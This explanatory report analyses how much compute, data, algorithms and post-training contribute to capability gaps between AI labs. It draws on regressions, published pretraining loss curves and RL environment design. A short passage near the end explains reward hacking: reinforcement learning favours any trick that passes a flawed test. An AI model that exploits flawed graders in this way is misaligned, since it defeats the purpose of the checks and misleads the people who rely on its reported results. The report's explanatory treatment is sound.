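That fit also shows how unstable a company effect can be. Nvidia is the most efficient developer in the full sample, but in this fit, where it is the baseline, all nine other labs are at least 2 log-odds ahead of it. At the fit's slope of 0.467, even the smallest of these leads is equivalent to more than 20,000 times the compute. Nvidia's large models can't be that inefficient, so a few odd data points probably produced the result.

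Models from the same company also differ a great deal. After controlling for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues find that a model at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A lab's average across all its models may therefore be a poor guide to its best one.

### The frontier result

Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale drives progress at the frontier. They found that compute accounted for 77% of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model in the last.

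Those percentages are shares of each model's performance above a very weak starting point. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the starting point is a small developer's model trained on about 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a millionth of Llama 2 70B's compute. A higher starting point would give compute a smaller share, because less of the improvement would come from scale. The 88% therefore doesn't mean 88% of OpenAI's lead over a rival comes from compute.

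Breaking down the change between the two models comes closer to what is needed. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 30.2%, a difference of 2.5 in log-odds. The same arithmetic works for two labs at about the same time. DeepSeek V3, released two months before GPT-4.5, scored 73.2%, and the last column below applies the study's coefficients to the gap between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.5.

| Source of the difference (log-odds) | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek V3 to GPT-4.5 |
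|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | 0 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.7 |

The first column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding. Compute was enough to account for the entire gain between 2023 and 2025, but GPT-4.5's inefficiency for an OpenAI model offset some of that gain. Between the two rivals, compute accounts for twice the gap and the company effect for about three quarters of it, while the individual-model term offsets most of that total. The breakdown shows only that GPT-4.5 scored lower than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its supposed size. GPT-4.5 may have been a disappointing model, or the supposed size may be wrong.

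Mertens and colleagues find that efficiency matters much more away from the frontier. They compared Google's Flan-UL2, which scored 16.6%, with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which scored 18.0% with about a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress added 0.7 to the log-odds and the company effect added 0.8, together making up for the 1.4 lost by using less compute.

Nvidia made Minitron by trimming a larger trained model and teaching the smaller network to imitate the original. The compute credited to Minitron, 10^21.4 FLOP, is enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens. That figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

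Microsoft's multiplier of 60 may have a similar origin, since Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text generated by bigger models. If so, much of the 60 comes from data, but producing that data took a lot of uncounted compute.

### Where the data is in the equation

None of the four terms is labelled "data", and all of them contain some.

The compute term, c, includes the number of training tokens. If labs split each increase in compute evenly between parameters and tokens on a logarithmic scale, as the Chinchilla scaling laws roughly recommend, half of compute's share is attributable to data quantity. In the full sample, counting tokens as data would then move 16 of compute's 32 percentage points to data.

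Gains from data that everyone can use appear in the regression as shared progress. When many developers adopt a public corpus such as FineWeb, their scores rise together, and the regression attributes the gain to the release period. Mertens and colleagues estimate shared progress at a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last. The middle period's coefficient implies a factor of 7.8, so all of the measured gain had arrived by mid-2024.

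The company effect includes a lab's lasting advantage in data curation. Mertens and colleagues define this effect to cover high-quality datasets and "teacher" models, whose outputs a developer trains on. But it also includes fine-tuning methods and engineering skill, and the regression cannot separate these factors.

The regression gives each company a single effect for the whole two and a half years, so the influence of data chosen for one model ends up in the leftover term, ε. This happens when a lab trains one model heavily on mathematics and its next on code, or acquires a dataset halfway through the sample. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that changes within a company go into ε, which is the largest of the four terms in the full sample.

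The company effect is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on data's contribution. For example, suppose two labs each have a company multiplier of 2. Lab A's data is ordinary, and its multiplier comes entirely from better algorithms. Lab B's data is worth a factor of 4, twice its multiplier, but inefficient training code halves its efficiency. B's data might be worth more than that if the lab also had extra tokens, which the regression would count as compute.

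The mathematics results are weak evidence that training data explains part of the gap between labs. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gain from shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. The spread between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer rose from 41-fold to 186-fold, and company effects played a somewhat larger role. The researchers suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. Training on more mathematical text and worked solutions is an obvious way to do that, but better fine-tuning methods would produce the same pattern.

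### Guessed compute

Because the leading closed labs don't publish parameter or token counts, Mertens and colleagues took the counts for 49 models from *Models Table*, a spreadsheet of estimates on LifeArchitect.ai. They describe this as a worthwhile trade-off, because without estimates the study would have had to exclude the leading closed models.

The estimates are rough. *Models Table* lists 6 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4 and 2 trillion for its successor, Claude Opus 4.1, released a few months later. It also counts all the parameters of mixture-of-experts models, although only the active ones should count toward compute. DeepSeek reported that V3 activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. The study's estimate for V3 is 10^25.8 FLOP, which fits the total count and is about 18 times too high, so DeepSeek looks much less efficient than it is.

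GPT-4.5, the model behind the 88% result, has the same problem on a larger scale. The study puts the model's training compute at 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would reach only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a third of the study's figure, and real training runs fall well short of full speed.

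Epoch AI's own estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixtieth of the study's figure. With that estimate and the same slope, compute would explain about 60% of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, instead of more than 100%.

However, Epoch AI's numbers can't simply replace the study's. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates a closed model's compute from its benchmark scores, using a curve of score against compute fitted to models whose compute is known. When tested on models with known compute, these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

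Inferring compute from benchmark scores assumes that labs are equally efficient, which is what the regression is supposed to test. If Anthropic had unusually good data, its models would score higher, and the method would wrongly attribute the difference to more compute. Epoch AI's score-based estimates are 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o. An analyst who fed them into the regression would find OpenAI and Anthropic about equally efficient, but only because the estimates were made on that assumption.

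An error in the estimate of a lab's compute causes an equally large error in its efficiency multiplier. If the compute estimates for all of OpenAI's models are 10 times too high, OpenAI's multiplier comes out 10 times too low. The estimated difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is a factor of 1.2, far smaller than the likely error in either lab's compute estimates.

Mertens and colleagues responded by rerunning the analysis without the models from LifeArchitect.ai. DeepSeek V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, and compute contributes 1.5 in log-odds to the improvement from Llama 2 70B. That improvement, from 30.2% to 73.2%, is 1.8 in log-odds, so compute would still account for about four fifths of it. The published total for this comparison is 2.5, apparently carried over from the GPT-4.5 version. The 1.5 still depends on the overstated compute figure for V3. With 18 times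 less compute, it would fall to about 0.5.

The rerun helps show that the broad finding about scale doesn't depend on one website's guesses. It can't help compare closed labs, because it drops the models needed for that.

### One test and an early cutoff

Using MMLU-Pro probably favours compute as an explanation for the gap. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they estimated a boundary, the score that only the top 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute exceed. They then fitted the boundary on older models and checked whether newer ones stayed below it.

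The boundary barely moved between periods on MMLU-Pro and three other tests, which agrees with the MIT study's finding of no shared progress after mid-2024, but it kept rising on MATH Level 5. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the best scores a 13-billion-parameter model could reach. From the earliest models in their data to the latest, that score rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

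They also found that models fresh from pretraining were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it in mathematics and instruction following. A test of broad knowledge therefore reflects little of the effect of a lab's post-training data, and comparing labs on such a test is likely to make them look more alike in everything except compute. The MIT study's mathematics rerun only partly addresses this problem. Compute's share at the frontier was still 75% in the first period and 73% in the last, but those shares are again measured from a very weak starting point.

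The sample also leaves out reasoning models, which Mertens and colleagues excluded because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they added back ten, including OpenAI's o1, the Shapley shares stayed the same, but ten models among 800 could hardly have changed them. The frontier became less dependent on scale, though compute was still the largest factor. Labs have since put far more effort into reinforcement learning, so company effects estimated on data up to March 2025 probably leave out much of what now separates the labs.

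Zhang and colleagues tested another 2,400 open-weight models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, after the MIT study's cutoff. The old boundaries mostly held, with the main exceptions in mathematics, where the best large models exceeded them. So the relationship between compute and MMLU-Pro scores seems to have lasted another year among open models. But Zhang and colleagues don't estimate company effects, and the boundary for the whole field could stay stable even if the labs beneath it differed widely.

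In the MIT study, Mertens and colleagues also tried two other shapes for the curve between compute and scores, replaced the three periods with quarters or a smooth monthly trend, and added IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the list of major developers. The results stayed much the same.

The regression also lets the slope on compute change over time. The slope was 0.64 in the first period, 0.13 higher in the second and 0.16 higher in the third, but neither increase was statistically significant. The standard errors were 0.17 and 0.19, so a real rise of that size could easily have gone undetected. If algorithms or data now give larger gains at larger scale, as some small experiments suggest, the regression would attribute part of those gains to compute.

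The comparison group is a less obvious problem. Only 122 of the 809 models come from the ten major developers. Many of the others are fine-tuned versions of another developer's model, and the study gives each of these the token count of the original model. A hobbyist's version of Llama, for example, inherits Meta's pretraining data. If the regression counts its score as a small developer's, the baseline already includes some of the major labs' data advantage, and the company effects understate that advantage.

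### Labs choose their compute

Even perfect figures for compute would leave a deeper statistical problem, which Parker Whitfill described in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), before the MIT study came out. The standard estimate, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, assumes that every lab's software (its algorithms and data) is equally good at any one date. Whitfill objects that software quality differs between labs, and that each lab decides how much compute to use after learning from smaller experiments how good its software is.

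In a simplified version of the model, with only the dataset size D, the true relationship is

ln L = ln B − β ln D − g × (year) − β × ε

L is the loss, B is a constant, β is the return to more data, g is yearly progress, and ε is how much better or worse a lab's software is than the average for that year. If labs with better software also use more data, their losses fall for both reasons, but because the analyst can't observe ε, the regression attributes the whole drop to data. It then overestimates β and underestimates the rate of software progress, g/β. If labs with better software use less data, the errors go the other way.

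Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. Firms with strong data engineering may be good at algorithms too. On the other hand, if Anthropic could beat xAI with a modest dataset, it would have less reason to pay for a huge one.

The bias can be large. Whitfill simulated data using the dataset sizes and dates from the standard study and a true improvement of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and software quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns that these figures depend on how much labs' software is assumed to vary.

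The standard study's estimate of the rate of progress may be too high. It used a β of about 0.04, while experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. Since the rate of progress is g divided by β, a β that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. On a logarithmic scale, a ninth of the study's threefold yearly gain is an improvement of about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho wrote for Epoch AI that the criticism is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

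The MIT study answers part of the objection. Its company effects allow one lab to be consistently better than another, which the older estimate ruled out. But they can't capture differences between one lab's own models, and labs also choose how much compute each model gets. If a lab saves its best data for its largest run, the regression will attribute some of the data's benefit to compute. A lab may also concentrate its most carefully made synthetic text in small models, which would bias the slope in the opposite direction. Since every multiplier is 10^(ν/β), an error in the slope affects all of them.

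Whitfill suggests experiments as one way to separate the effect of compute from that of software quality. Another is to find something that changed a lab's compute without changing the quality of its software. A late delivery of chips might work, provided the lab didn't use the delay to improve its data. Nobody has yet published such a comparison for the frontier labs.

Ho and colleagues avoided part of the problem by estimating the return to compute within single generations of Llama models. They also dropped models trained on other models' outputs. Their estimates of yearly software progress still ranged from no gain to 50-fold, depending on which Llama generation they used to estimate that return. Using the method to compare OpenAI and Anthropic would also mean assuming that both labs get the same return from compute as Meta did.

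## Reading the pretraining loss curves that labs have published

Regressions across labs have to rely on guesses about compute, because closed labs don't publish it. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of their successive base models (models as they stand when pretraining ends). Because these curves leave out post-training, they help show how much of a lab's progress came from pretraining, but they don't yet show how much came from data.

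### How to calculate log-perplexity

OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is another name for pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

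log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average is 1.15. Half of the total comes from the token with a probability of 0.1. The geometric mean of the four probabilities is e^−1.15, or about 32%.

Loss also measures compression, because a model that predicts a file well can be used to store it in fewer bits. This is why Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor on a very large body of data.

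### What OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki wants AI developers to compare their models by loss and use it in shared safety standards, and judged this worth giving competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, the data cover 13 models. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

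overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column converts each one to a typical probability, as above.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
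| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The differences look small, but a model at 0.76 would compress the same code into about a sixth less space than GPT-4.

### Three years of progress with little change in loss

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss differed little between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

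OpenAI's models improved greatly in the meantime. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, apparently on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By the conversion used earlier, that 22-point gain is equivalent to about 250 times the effective compute. Much of it came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. GPT-5.2 later scored 152, according to Epoch AI, which also finds that progress on the index sped up at about the time labs turned to reasoning models.

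So most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025 came from outside pretraining. Any contribution from data in those years probably came largely through the problems, graders and worked examples used in post-training.

OpenAI's pretraining data and algorithms may have kept improving even though loss stayed flat. A lab can use a better corpus to reach a lower loss, or to reach the same loss with a smaller model that costs less to train and run. If GPT-4o took half as much compute as GPT-4 to reach the same loss, its recipe would have had a compute multiplier of 2, but a chart of loss against release date would show no change.

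Open-weight models give a different split. Vladimir Ivanov, who did the work at the research group Aether, took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. In Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, the fitted equation has the form

ECI score = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date)

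The fit explains 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores rise by an estimated 6.9 points a year (the coefficient c, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as overall progress, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

Better pretraining therefore accompanied the other half or so of the progress. That is far more than OpenAI's flat curve implies for 2023 to 2025, and the difference may be due as much to the period as to the labs. The coefficient c also includes anything else that improved over time without lowering the loss, so it doesn't measure post-training alone. Ivanov found that restricting the sample to one lab could change the result more than other checks did, and is unsure whether the result holds for closed labs.

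### Why the loss began to fall faster

Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight segments to OpenAI's data, leaving out an unreleased internal model, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. Under a scaling law with fixed exponents, steady growth in compute makes loss fall more slowly over time, because each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss. Something else must have changed for the loss to fall faster.

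The factor of seven can mislead because it averages over an uneven period. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by 0.07 to 0.09 between 2022 and February 2026. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08 and took at most 15 months, a rate of at least 0.06 a year. The loss therefore fell, stayed nearly level for almost three years, and then fell again. A convincing explanation has to cover the pause as well as the acceleration. Each slope also rests on few models, since the two segments have about a dozen points between them.

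In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI applied that backlog of ordinary human research and then trained on computing capacity it had not been using for pretraining. The five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave room for a large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

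Mowshowitz's list of scores offers some support. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, so the first part of the fast decline brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached with a big model. Later models had much lower losses, which a simple recovery doesn't explain.

Some of the fall in loss must come from more compute, because OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run yet. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much without knowing the compute used for each model. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

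Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently, not from having more of it. Efficiency here includes better data.

**AI help with research.** The best evidence for this explanation comes from another lab, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI had sped up the lab's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and Anthropic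 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, disputes that reading of Anthropic's acceleration. On the public index, each lab's progress roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up may be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which arrived later than it did at OpenAI. This could explain an index score but not OpenAI's loss curve, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which would place the largest effects after the acceleration in the chart.

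OpenAI tested its models on code, and the training of recent models focuses more on code. The philosopher Toby Ord therefore objected that the chart does not separate general improvement from a change in the training mixture. Raschka also expects some pretraining gains to come from "figuring out how much code to put in the training mix".

Ivanov's data bear on this objection. Ivanov measured each open-weight base model's loss on web text, code and miscellaneous text, and the three sets of losses correlated strongly. The 52% changed little whichever set was used. This is reassuring about broad trends, but it shows only that open-weight models that predict code well also tend to predict other text well. A lab that sharply raised the share of code in its training data between two generations could still see an unusually large fall in loss on a code test.

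Ord also worries that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of held-out text and that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the whole file equally well will have a loss about 5% higher. At a loss of 0.90, the increase is about 0.05, or two years of progress at the slow rate. An uncorrected tokenizer change in 2024 could therefore have hidden a real improvement during the pause, but it could not have produced a break in February 2026.

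METR's analysis discusses what additional data would help, and Ajeya Cotra, one of its contributors, hopes that other companies will publish their losses too. Telling the explanations apart would take data of roughly these kinds:

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Delayed work and unused chips | Dates of each change to the recipe, and losses from the smaller runs OpenAI made during the pause |
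| More compute | Parameters, training tokens and FLOP for each model on the chart |
| Better algorithms | Old and new recipes trained on the same text with the same compute |
| AI help with research | Records of which improvements AI systems found or tested, and how long comparable work took before |
| Better data, or more code | One recipe trained on the old corpus and the new one, tested on prose as well as code |
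| Measurement artefact | Loss per character on a larger and more varied test set |

Nobody outside OpenAI has any of these. The delayed-work explanation fits the pause best and needs the fewest new assumptions, but data could still have played a large role, since two years of delayed research could easily include two years of work on the corpus.

### Anthropic's curve, and why it can't be set against OpenAI's

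On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that labs rarely share this kind of data. The article has one chart for Anthropic's models and another for OpenAI's, and loss falls over time in both. Several problems make it hard to tell which lab pretrains better by putting the curves on one chart.

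The first is the test text. OpenAI tested on its private code, so Anthropic presumably used something else. Some texts are much harder to predict than others. In the SlimPajama experiment described earlier, the same model had a perplexity of 42.7 on Common Crawl text and 5.2 on GitHub code. In log-perplexity these are 3.75 and 1.65, and the difference is 14 times as large as the fall from GPT-4 to OpenAI's model at 0.76. Even a slightly easier test could make one lab appear several years ahead.

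Labs also use different tokenizers, which makes their losses harder to compare. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that two models of equal capacity will have very different losses per token if their vocabularies differ in size. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens removes most of this problem, provided that both labs do it.

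A small test sample is also a bigger problem for comparisons between labs than for comparisons within one. If the losses on single tokens had a standard deviation of 2, an average over 10,000 independent tokens would have a standard error of 0.02, about as much as OpenAI's loss fell each year before 2026. Much of this error cancels when one lab tests all its models on the same tokens, but it doesn't cancel between labs that use different texts.

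Even if the tests were identical, a difference in loss would be hard to convert into a compute multiplier, because the conversion depends on the loss floor E in the scaling law, and nobody has published E for OpenAI's code. In small transformers, Gundlach and colleagues found that the loss above the floor is proportional to compute to the power −0.093. With that exponent, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 7 times the effective compute if the floor is zero, and about 130 times if it is 0.5. The axis also doesn't show physical compute, so we can't separate its contribution to either figure from that of data and algorithms.

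The last problem, and the most important one for measuring data, is that loss favours the model whose training text is most like the test. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared their corpora by benchmark scores. If two labs had equal compute and algorithms, but one devoted 40% of its tokens to code and the other 20%, the first would probably have the lower loss on OpenAI's test, and the second on a test made of novels and news. The difference would come from data, but it would reflect a choice about what to train on that either lab could have made.

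### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool", partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The objections are to Pachocki's proposal to use it as a limit on AI development. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, since it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Labs could also game it, and a limit on it would push them to get more out of reinforcement learning. As Lorica notes, reinforcement learning has its own problems in making models behave as intended, and labs waiting at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

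The first of these objections applies equally to comparing labs. If one lab has a lower loss but another has the better finished model, the loss curves will rank them in the wrong order. Loss can at best measure the part of the capability gap that exists before post-training.

Gaming is less of a worry today because neither lab gains much from a distorted curve, but that would change if regulators or investors started to rely on the curves. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its log-perplexity is infinite however capable it is. A lab could use a subtler version of this to look less advanced, or add training text that resembles the test to look more advanced.

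### What would make the curves comparable

Mowshowitz argues that at first it matters little whether scores are comparable between labs, because the change in each lab's own scores over time is informative. Working out how much each factor contributes to the gap between labs, though, requires a common test.

Researchers have already built most of what such a test needs. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected that testers usually report perplexity on a single collection mixing many kinds of language. Their benchmark, Ai2's *Paloma*, measures how well a model fits each of 546 domains separately. Results in that form would show whether one lab's lead extended across all kinds of text or was limited to one kind, such as Python.

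Ivanov's study is a working example on a smaller scale. It uses nine datasets, three each for web text, code and miscellaneous text. All are newer than the training data of every model tested, so no model could have memorised them. The study normalises the losses to remove the effect of the tokenizer. The code is public, but copyright prevents Ivanov from posting the test text. A test for frontier labs would need fresh text for each round, because a published test set soon ends up in some model's training data.

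Outsiders can run this kind of test on open-weight models but not on the base models of closed labs, which would have to run it themselves or give an independent evaluator access. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic show that a lab will sometimes let outsiders review internal performance data and training compute. But Anthropic said it made redactions because the information could accelerate other developers, and a lab could give the same reason for withholding its compute figures here.

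With a common test, an analyst could say how much of the gap between two labs was already there at the end of pretraining. With compute figures for each model, the analyst could then separate scale from everything else. Separating data from algorithms would still require each lab to publish the loss of at least one extra model, trained with its current recipe on an older corpus. A lab that already compares corpora before every large run probably has that number, and a result from a moderately sized run would be enough to start with.

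## Estimating the contribution of post-training data

Pretraining loss does not measure what a lab gains from the tasks and expert examples it uses after pretraining. An analyst can look for the data's contribution by checking whether a lab leads in the subjects it bought data for, comparing labs' spending, or retraining a model without some of the data. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the first two methods, because retraining requires the lab's own tasks.

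### From a bug report to an automatic score

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes recent post-training as dominated by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check whether the model succeeded. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a shift in the tasks from simple questions with known answers to complex environments such as a working software project.

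Software suits this training partly because so much raw material is free. According to *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, the code-hosting site GitHub has 28 million public repositories (project folders with their full history). Each year they gain over a billion saved changes and 500 million merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted).

Suppose a public library for handling dates crashes on 29 February. A user reports the bug, and a volunteer submits a fix along with a new test. A company that builds RL environments could turn this episode into a task as follows:

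1. Copy the repository as it stood just before the fix, and install everything it needs in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer.
2. Run the project's tests on the old code and again on the volunteer's corrected code. The leap-day test fails on the old code and passes on the new, so it can detect a successful fix. The project's 300 other tests pass both times, so they can detect a fix that breaks something else.
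3. Rewrite the user's report as an instruction, and hide the new test, the volunteer's fix and all later project history from the model.
4. Let the model read files, edit them and run commands until it submits a solution.
5. Copy the solution into a clean sandbox and run all 301 tests. The score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

If the volunteer hadn't written a test, the company could ask a model to write one. *The Jagged AI Frontier* notes that writing a test is usually easier than fixing the bug.

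The lab then has its model attempt the task many times. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training compares each attempt's score with the average score for the same task. If successes score 1, failures score 0, and two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

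If a model attempts a task eight times and every attempt gets the same score, it learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds 1% of the time fails all eight attempts 92% of the time, while one that succeeds 25% of the time does so only 10% of the time. The same task can therefore be useful for training one model but useless for a weaker model or for one that always solves it.

Automatic scorers also make mistakes. A test that requires one exact error message will reject a correct fix that words the message differently. A test that checks only 29 February 2024 will accept code that fails on every other leap day. Reinforcement learning makes the second mistake worse because it makes any trick that earns a score of 1 more likely, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

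In law and medicine, no test suite exists, so a supplier can hire a professional to write a realistic problem, a sample answer and a rubric listing what a good answer must contain. A language model grades each attempt against the rubric, and the grades are used as the score for reinforcement learning. The lab can also fine-tune a model to imitate the professional's answer, or have experts choose the better of two answers and train on their choices.

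Post-training data is expensive. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Suppliers also sell recordings of people using software, which labs call trajectories. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that in China, one trajectory of an app user's behaviour costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440), and a workplace task with every step recorded costs about 10,000 yuan. At those prices, 10,000 app trajectories cost 10 to 30 million yuan.

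### Why tasks and training methods are hard to separate

Reinforcement learning requires tasks, and scored tasks add little without a training method that can use the scores. If a model gains 9 points when a lab adds both the tasks and the method, and nothing when it adds either alone, the gain comes from the combination. A Shapley split would assign 4.5 points to each, but only because it divides a joint gain equally when neither part works alone.

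A lab can get some benefit from fine-tuning on worked solutions without reinforcement learning, and *The Jagged AI Frontier* reports that this approach worked surprisingly well for chat. After ChatGPT came out, many developers believed that only reinforcement learning could match it, but fine-tuning on chat data closed much of the gap. DPO, a simpler method that trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, almost closed the rest.

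Other skills depend more on the method. For example, a developer could fine-tune a model on a perfect set of examples of admitting ignorance. The model would learn to admit ignorance at a certain rate in certain situations, but the examples can't reflect what this particular model knows. Reinforcement learning can take that into account because it scores the model's own answers. The useful information comes from the interaction between the task and the model, so a developer can't buy it in advance.

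There is also an accounting problem, which Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) discusses using OpenAI's step from o1 to o3. OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3, and it probably had to build many new environments to use that compute well. Whether the environments count as algorithms, compute or data depends on how OpenAI made them:

| How a lab gets more tasks | Closest category |
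|---|---|
| Engineers write better code for finding or filtering material | Algorithms |
| Engineers write a program that generates tasks | Unclear |
| A model generates tasks, and more compute yields more of them | Compute |
| The lab pays people to build tasks, or buys them | Data |

Redwood Research gives three reasons to keep the last row separate from algorithms. Bought tasks don't multiply the value of training compute the way a better algorithm does, a lab can keep accumulating them as long as it has money, and they don't reduce to a few ideas or a small amount of code. The third reason matters for a gap between labs because an engineer who changes jobs can remember an idea and use it at the new lab, but can't do that with 50,000 hand-built environments.

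The joint gain from data and method doesn't complicate the comparison when two labs use similar training methods. Suppose labs A and B both know how to do reinforcement learning and have the same compute, but B has more and better tasks. B's lead then comes from data, even though those tasks would have been nearly useless before anybody developed the method.

### Leads that match the tasks a lab bought

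Extra compute tends to help with every kind of work, so if a lab leads only in the fields where it bought training tasks, data is the more likely cause.

To estimate how much a purchase of post-training data contributed to a capability gap, an analyst would need scores from before and after the purchase. In an invented example, lab B leads lab A by 5 points in law and 4 points in other subjects. B buys a large set of legal tasks, and its next model leads A's by 10 points in law and still by 4 in other subjects. The lead in law grew by 5 points and the lead in other subjects did not change, so the estimated effect of the tasks is 5 points. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences.

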